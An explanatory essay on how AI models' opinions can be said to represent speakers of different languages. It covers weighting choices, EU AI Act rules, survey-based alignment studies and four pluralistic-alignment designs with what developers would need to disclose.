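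- Miniature: the parts have the same proportions as the population. If 30% of a language's speakers oppose a law, 30% of the model's answers oppose it.
- Coverage: every relevant kind of person or view appears, however rare it is.
- Typical case: one example stands for the ordinary member of a group.
- Acting on behalf of people: someone speaks or decides for others, as a lawyer does for a client, whether or not the two are alike.

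A dataset that is a miniature of the users, with each language in proportion, can include too little of the smaller languages. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 sample conversations in 20 languages for post-training, and 1% of its users write in Icelandic. A miniature would contain 100 Icelandic conversations, which may be too few for the model to learn from. Equal shares would give Icelandic 500, but the collection would no longer match the users. Some researchers call a collection with equal shares representative too. Chasalow and Levy cite Buolamwini and Raji, who use "user-representative" for datasets in which all subgroups of users are the same size.

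No small group can match its population in every respect. Chasalow and Levy retell a Jorge Luis Borges story in which a group tries to set up a congress to represent all of humanity. One member might represent cattlemen, but also Uruguayans and men with red beards. The only perfect congress turns out to be the whole world. Similarly, a developer who matches speakers by age and nationality can still fail to match them by religion.

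Choosing a typical case is riskier still, because the choice usually depends on somebody's idea of normal. For *Middletown* (1929), a bestselling study of American life, Robert and Helen Lynd looked for a city "as representative as possible" and chose Muncie, Indiana. They also wanted a homogeneous, native-born population, which they admitted was unusual for an industrial city, and they left Black residents' answers out of their results. Newspapers still treated the book as a portrait of America.

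Pitkin defines representativeness as likeness, so a body stands for people by resembling them. But resembling people does not give them a say in what happens. In 1862 an American farming magazine asked readers in every town to pick a man of good judgement to report on the local crops, and the Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. These reporters spoke for their neighbours because they were better at estimating a harvest. When their figures proved inaccurate in the 1920s, farmers began reporting only on their own farms, and random sampling eventually replaced the volunteers. The samples resembled the farmers more closely, but they ended the long relationships through which farmers had taken part. Similarly, a model could match the opinions of Indonesian speakers to the percentage point even if none of them had ever had a say in how it behaves.

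### The wording of the EU's AI Act

Under European law, whether data is representative depends on a system's purpose and the people it is meant to be used on. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which gives the relevant part of the AI Act as amended in July 2026, datasets for training, validating and testing certain systems must be "sufficiently representative" in view of the system's intended purpose. They must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system is meant to be used, and take account of the geographical and other settings in which it will work. Suppose a company trains a tool for screening job applicants in Lisbon entirely on Brazilian applications. The company would have to address the difference in setting, even though the applications are in the right language.

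The wording is sensible but would settle little about chatbots. The article sets no figure for "sufficiently", and it covers the data rather than the answers, which can differ greatly from the data after post-training. It also applies only to high-risk systems, which according to the law firm DLA Piper include many used in areas such as education, employment, migration and the courts. A chatbot that answers the public's questions about politics does not obviously fall into any of these areas, though a hiring tool built on the same model would.

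The requirement also does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by EU product law, the date is now 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation at national level.

Developers of high-risk AI systems already had a legal basis for processing sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or religion, to detect and correct bias. The same regulation extends that basis to developers of other AI systems and models, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. Without such data, a developer would struggle to find out whether its model serves a religious minority worse than other speakers of the same language.

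### One statement, four percentages

Even when everyone wants a miniature, the choice of population can decide the result. Take three invented languages and a statement on which their speakers disagree:

| Language | Share of speakers | Share of text | Share of users | Speakers who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 30% | 80% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| C | 20% | 60% | 40% | 20% |

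Weighting each language by its amount of text gives an overall agreement of 0.10 × 80 + 0.30 × 50 + 0.60 × 20 = 35%. Agreement is 47% when the languages are weighted by number of users, 50% when they are weighted equally, and 59% when they are weighted by number of speakers. From the same set of opinions, a model that always stated the majority view would agree with the statement if it represented speakers and disagree if it represented users.

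The weights also determine how much influence each person has. Weighting languages by their amount of text gives one speaker of language C as much influence as 15 speakers of language A. Weighting languages equally reduces this ratio to 2.5, and only weighting them by number of speakers gives each person equal influence.

Most of these choices can be defended. Weighting by speakers treats people equally, including those who never use a chatbot but are affected by it. Weighting by users favours the people who will read the answers. The 47% figure is based on the assumption that users think like other speakers of their language. If users in language A were younger and only 60% of them agreed, it would drop to 41%. Counting languages equally keeps small ones visible, and Anthropic did this when it drew equally on 20 languages to study Claude's values. Weighting by text is the hardest to justify,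 unless the aim is to study the text itself. Yet a developer who pools whatever is online gets something close to it without choosing it.

A model could avoid the sum by agreeing 80% of the time in A, 50% in B and 20% in C. The developer would then have chosen to represent the speakers of the prompt language in each answer. The developer would still need a common weighting for anything that applies in every language, such as the list of requests the model refuses.

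### Measuring closeness to a survey

Researchers usually test representativeness by giving a model the questions from an opinion survey and comparing its answers with people's. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, scored the match between two sets of answers as

A = (1/|Q|) Σ [1 − W(q)/(N − 1)],

where |Q| is the number of questions, N is the number of possible answers to a question, and the sum runs over all questions q. W(q) is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps along the scale by which answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the model and the people are at opposite ends of every scale.

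In an invented example, 40% of people strongly agree with a statement, 30% agree, 20% disagree and 10% strongly disagree. A model that always gives the most common answer, "strongly agree", is one step away from people's answers on average and scores 0.67. A model that always answers "agree" scores 0.73. A model that picks among the four answers at random scores 0.83, higher than either, even though its answers use no information about people's opinions. A model can therefore score high just by spreading its answers across the options.

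Santurkar and colleagues used 1,498 questions from Pew Research polls to compare nine models with the American public and with 60 groups within it. On most topics, the models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change, and training on human feedback seemed to widen the gap. One model with such training, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. It scored 0.71 for closeness to political moderates, while Ada, a small model with only pretraining, scored 0.82. The random model in the example is a reason to be cautious about Ada's higher score.

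All nine models that Santurkar and colleagues tested represented some groups poorly, including widowed people, Mormons and people over 65. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group helped only modestly. The researchers did not want developers simply to maximise how closely models match people's opinions, since matching a group's racist views would be undesirable and no model can match both parties on abortion.

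Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) made a worldwide comparison in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They asked an Anthropic model 2,556 questions from international surveys and used a similar score that ignores the order of the options. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

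Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish did not move the model's answers towards those of people who speak these languages. Even when asked in Russian, the model gave answers closer to Americans' than to Russians'. This suggests that a model's answers in a language may not reflect its speakers' opinions. However, the result comes from only one model, which was trained mostly on English text and on feedback from North Americans.

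Naming a country in the question brought the model's answers closer to those of people in that country, but sometimes through stereotypes that hid disagreement among them. About 31% of Russians call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, roughly the same share as in the United States. When asked how a Russian would answer, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9% and explained that Russians tend to hold conservative views. It gave "morally acceptable" 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians choose that answer.

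### Newer tests, and how far to trust them

In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), the models' answers for different countries clustered near the middle of the scale, far from the survey results. A country whose people hold moderate views could therefore look well represented even if the model had no information about it. Asking in a country's own language typically brought the answers closer to the survey results, which is more encouraging than the result from 2023.

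Anthropic trains Claude partly on a constitution, a written set of principles. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 the World Values Survey questions that countries disagree about most and compared its answers with those of 90 countries. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84), and the United States ranked 14th.

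On 31 of the 47 questions with enough data, Claude's answer lay outside the range of the national averages. Pourdavood describes these as positions that no human population holds. This makes the difference sound more dramatic than it is, because the comparison is between a single respondent and national averages. Claude rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02. A country can only average 9.02 if some of its people answer 10, so many people share Claude's position. But Claude's answers lack the variety found within even the most liberal country. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs to 40 of the 47 questions.

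Pourdavood also rewrote the questions as requests for advice and added a sentence saying which of 12 countries the user was writing from. Claude's tone changed a little, but the advice hardly did. The position behind the advice changed in only 138 of 545 combinations of question and country. Of those 138, 60% moved towards the country's survey answers and 40% moved away. Claude explicitly left the matter to the user's culture or values in 3.5% of replies. Claude Sonnet 4 also judged the positions itself, though a human who rated 40 of the replies agreed closely with its ratings.

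All of these results depend on how the researchers formatted the questions. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models of the time 180 survey questions and changed only the format, either by reversing the order of the options or by having the model reply with a number instead of the option's text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the same survey, so a change of format alone could make a model's answers look like those of a different country.

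Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving people in different countries and reported that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues later also found unequal preferences when the model had to choose, but when they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

Researchers also told models to answer as people from particular countries. Even with prompts optimised for this, the models' answers were on average 1.94 times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from one another. For example, people from another country would usually be a better guide to German opinion than a model imitating Germans. Part of this gap may arise because national averages are less extreme than any one respondent's answers.

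Khan and colleagues do not conclude that survey tests are worthless. Santurkar and colleagues had repeated theirs with different prompt formats and option orders, and their results held up. When Pourdavood removed the instruction that introduced the survey, Claude refused far more questions, but the answers it did give barely changed. Several teams have also found that models' answers are generally close to Western opinion. A difference of a few places in a ranking of countries deserves much less trust, especially if it comes from a single prompt layout.

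### Four designs

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways in which a model could serve people who disagree, and public input exercises add a fourth:

- Match local opinion. The model gives each answer as often as the population does.
- Show the range. The reply sets out every reasonable answer.
- Let users steer. The model answers from whatever perspective the user asks for, within limits.
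- Let affected people choose the rules. They decide on the principles, and the developer trains the model to follow them.

Matching local opinion suits tasks such as testing a survey before paying for a real one. Sorensen and colleagues are less sure what it would mean for a general chatbot, and they ask "who is the target distribution?" without answering.

Under one definition, an answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Presenting every reasonable answer risks false balance, where a fringe view gets the same space as a well-supported one. One suggested remedy is to state how much support each view has, though models were poor at this in 2024. Researchers first produced replies covering several views by combining a general model with several models trained on particular communities, while *Overton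 Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to produce them.

Current models do not help all sides equally. Amayuelas and colleagues gave 11 models pairs of requests, one for the case in favour of a policy and one for the case against, and had another model judge whether both got equally good help. It found unequal help in 14.5% of pairs overall, and in 25% to 40% of pairs on gender, immigration and climate change, where all 11 models leaned the same way.

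The best-known exercise in public rule-making took place in the United States, where, as Pourdavood reports, Huang and colleagues (2024) used Polis, an online deliberation platform, to gather principles for a model from about 1,000 people. The resulting model showed less bias on several measures than one trained on the researchers' own principles, but Huang and colleagues acknowledged that the group was not globally representative. Preference studies such as PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues released the same year, aim to include a wider public by collecting people's judgements of chatbots. Judging answers gives people less power than writing rules, because the developer still decides what to do with the judgements.

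### Languages that cross borders

International surveys sample countries, so a developer who wants a model to match the speakers of Spanish or Arabic has to combine several national results. Suppose 70% of people agree with a statement in a country with 90 million speakers, and 20% agree in a country with 10 million. Across both countries, 65% agree. A model that matches this combined figure is 45 points too high for the smaller country.

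Showing the range of views avoids this if the reply says where each view is common. Steering should also work, since a user can name her country, but Pourdavood's results suggest that Claude would change little besides its tone. People who write rules for a whole language would have to decide how many seats each country gets, which raises the weighting problem again.

### Minorities within a language

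Matching local opinion treats a minority worse than it first appears. If 90% of speakers hold one view and 10% another, the model states the minority's view in 10% of conversations regardless of who is asking, so each member of the minority has a 90% chance of hearing the majority's view.

A range of views would include both, provided that the smaller one counts as reasonable. Under a rule that includes any view with at least 10% support, an opinion held by a quarter of the people who speak language C would be included if the population is speakers of C. It would be excluded if the population is speakers of all three languages, because only 5% of them hold it.

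Steering lets members of a minority ask for what they want, but the model may answer with a stereotype, as it did for Russians. Sorensen and colleagues warn of this risk when a group is defined too broadly. Some people also have good reason not to tell a chatbot that they are gay or have left their religion. In public rule-making, a random group of 1,000 people will include about ten from a minority that makes up 1% of the population. Organisers can invite more of them, but Chasalow and Levy point out that calls for representative participation often leave unclear whether "representative" means proportional numbers, a variety of views or extra places for marginalised groups.

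### Majorities with unjust views

In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black customers the same premium as white customers for two-thirds of the benefit. They cited census data, which showed higher mortality among Black Americans so soon after slavery. According to Chasalow and Levy, campaigners answered that those rates could change, and that Black customers had a right to equal treatment whatever the figures. Several northern states passed laws against the practice.

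If most speakers think a group deserves fewer rights, any model that accurately matches opinion will repeat that view to most users. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest excluding unreasonable answers. But they count widely supported views as reasonable, so a range of reasonable answers would include the unjust majority's view unless the developer added a separate restriction. A developer that lets users steer the model needs a similar restriction, and people who write the model's rules can vote for unjust ones.

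Every design therefore needs some limits that do not depend on opinion. This also affects how Claude's extreme answers should be judged. On whether women should have equal rights, Claude gave the maximum score of 11, above the highest national average of 10.74, and it is hard to see why it should have given a lower one.

### People who cannot answer freely

Where people fear the government, a survey partly measures what they dare to say. If 40% oppose their rulers and half of those hide it, 80% will appear loyal instead of 60%. A model that matches the survey will overstate loyalty by 20 points, and the error cannot be corrected using text from a controlled press. Some populations are missing from survey data for more ordinary reasons. For example, the data Pourdavood used had no national averages for India.

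Presenting a range of views requires less precise evidence, because it is enough to know that a view exists and is serious. Exiles and banned writers can show this, but not how common the view is at home. Steering lets users ask for the opposition's views, but they may not ask if they worry about who else can read the conversation. Public rule-making works badly if the government can influence who takes part or punish participants afterwards. In that case, advocates who know the country may represent its people better than a sample that resembles them, much as the crop reporters did for farmers.

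Across these cases, showing the range of reasonable views works best for contested questions. It can handle borders, hidden opinions and most minorities without exact percentages. However, someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and at present the developer does.

### What developers would have to disclose

Users can judge such decisions only if they know about them, and the designs call for different information:

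| Design | What the developer would need to publish |
|---|---|
| Match local opinion | The population, the survey and its date, the weight of each country or group, and how well the match holds when the wording changes |
| Show the range | Who decides what is reasonable, how much support a view needs and among whom, and which views the developer excludes |
| Let users steer | The default perspective, what users can change, what they cannot, and whether the system guesses a perspective from the prompt language |
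| Let affected people choose the rules | How it chose the participants, which countries and languages they came from, and which of their proposals it rejected |

EU law requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of the content used to train it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The law firm Shoosmiths' *AI transparency a legal turning point* says the official template covers the linguistic and demographic characteristics of the data. That could help outsiders estimate how much of the text is in each language, but it would not show whose opinions the developer wants the answers to match.

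Developers should also disclose how they got their test results, since they could try several layouts and publish only the most flattering result. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their methods before running a test, as social scientists often do, and have others try to disprove the result. Anthropic has suggested profiling the values a model expresses before and after its release. Publishing those profiles for each language would let outsiders spot unexpected shifts.

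A useful disclosure for the three invented languages could be short: the model agrees with the statement 59% of the time, which matches the share of speakers across all three languages who agreed in a survey from a given year, with each person counted once. A speaker of language C, where only 20% agree, could then see why the answers seem foreign to her and which choice to dispute.
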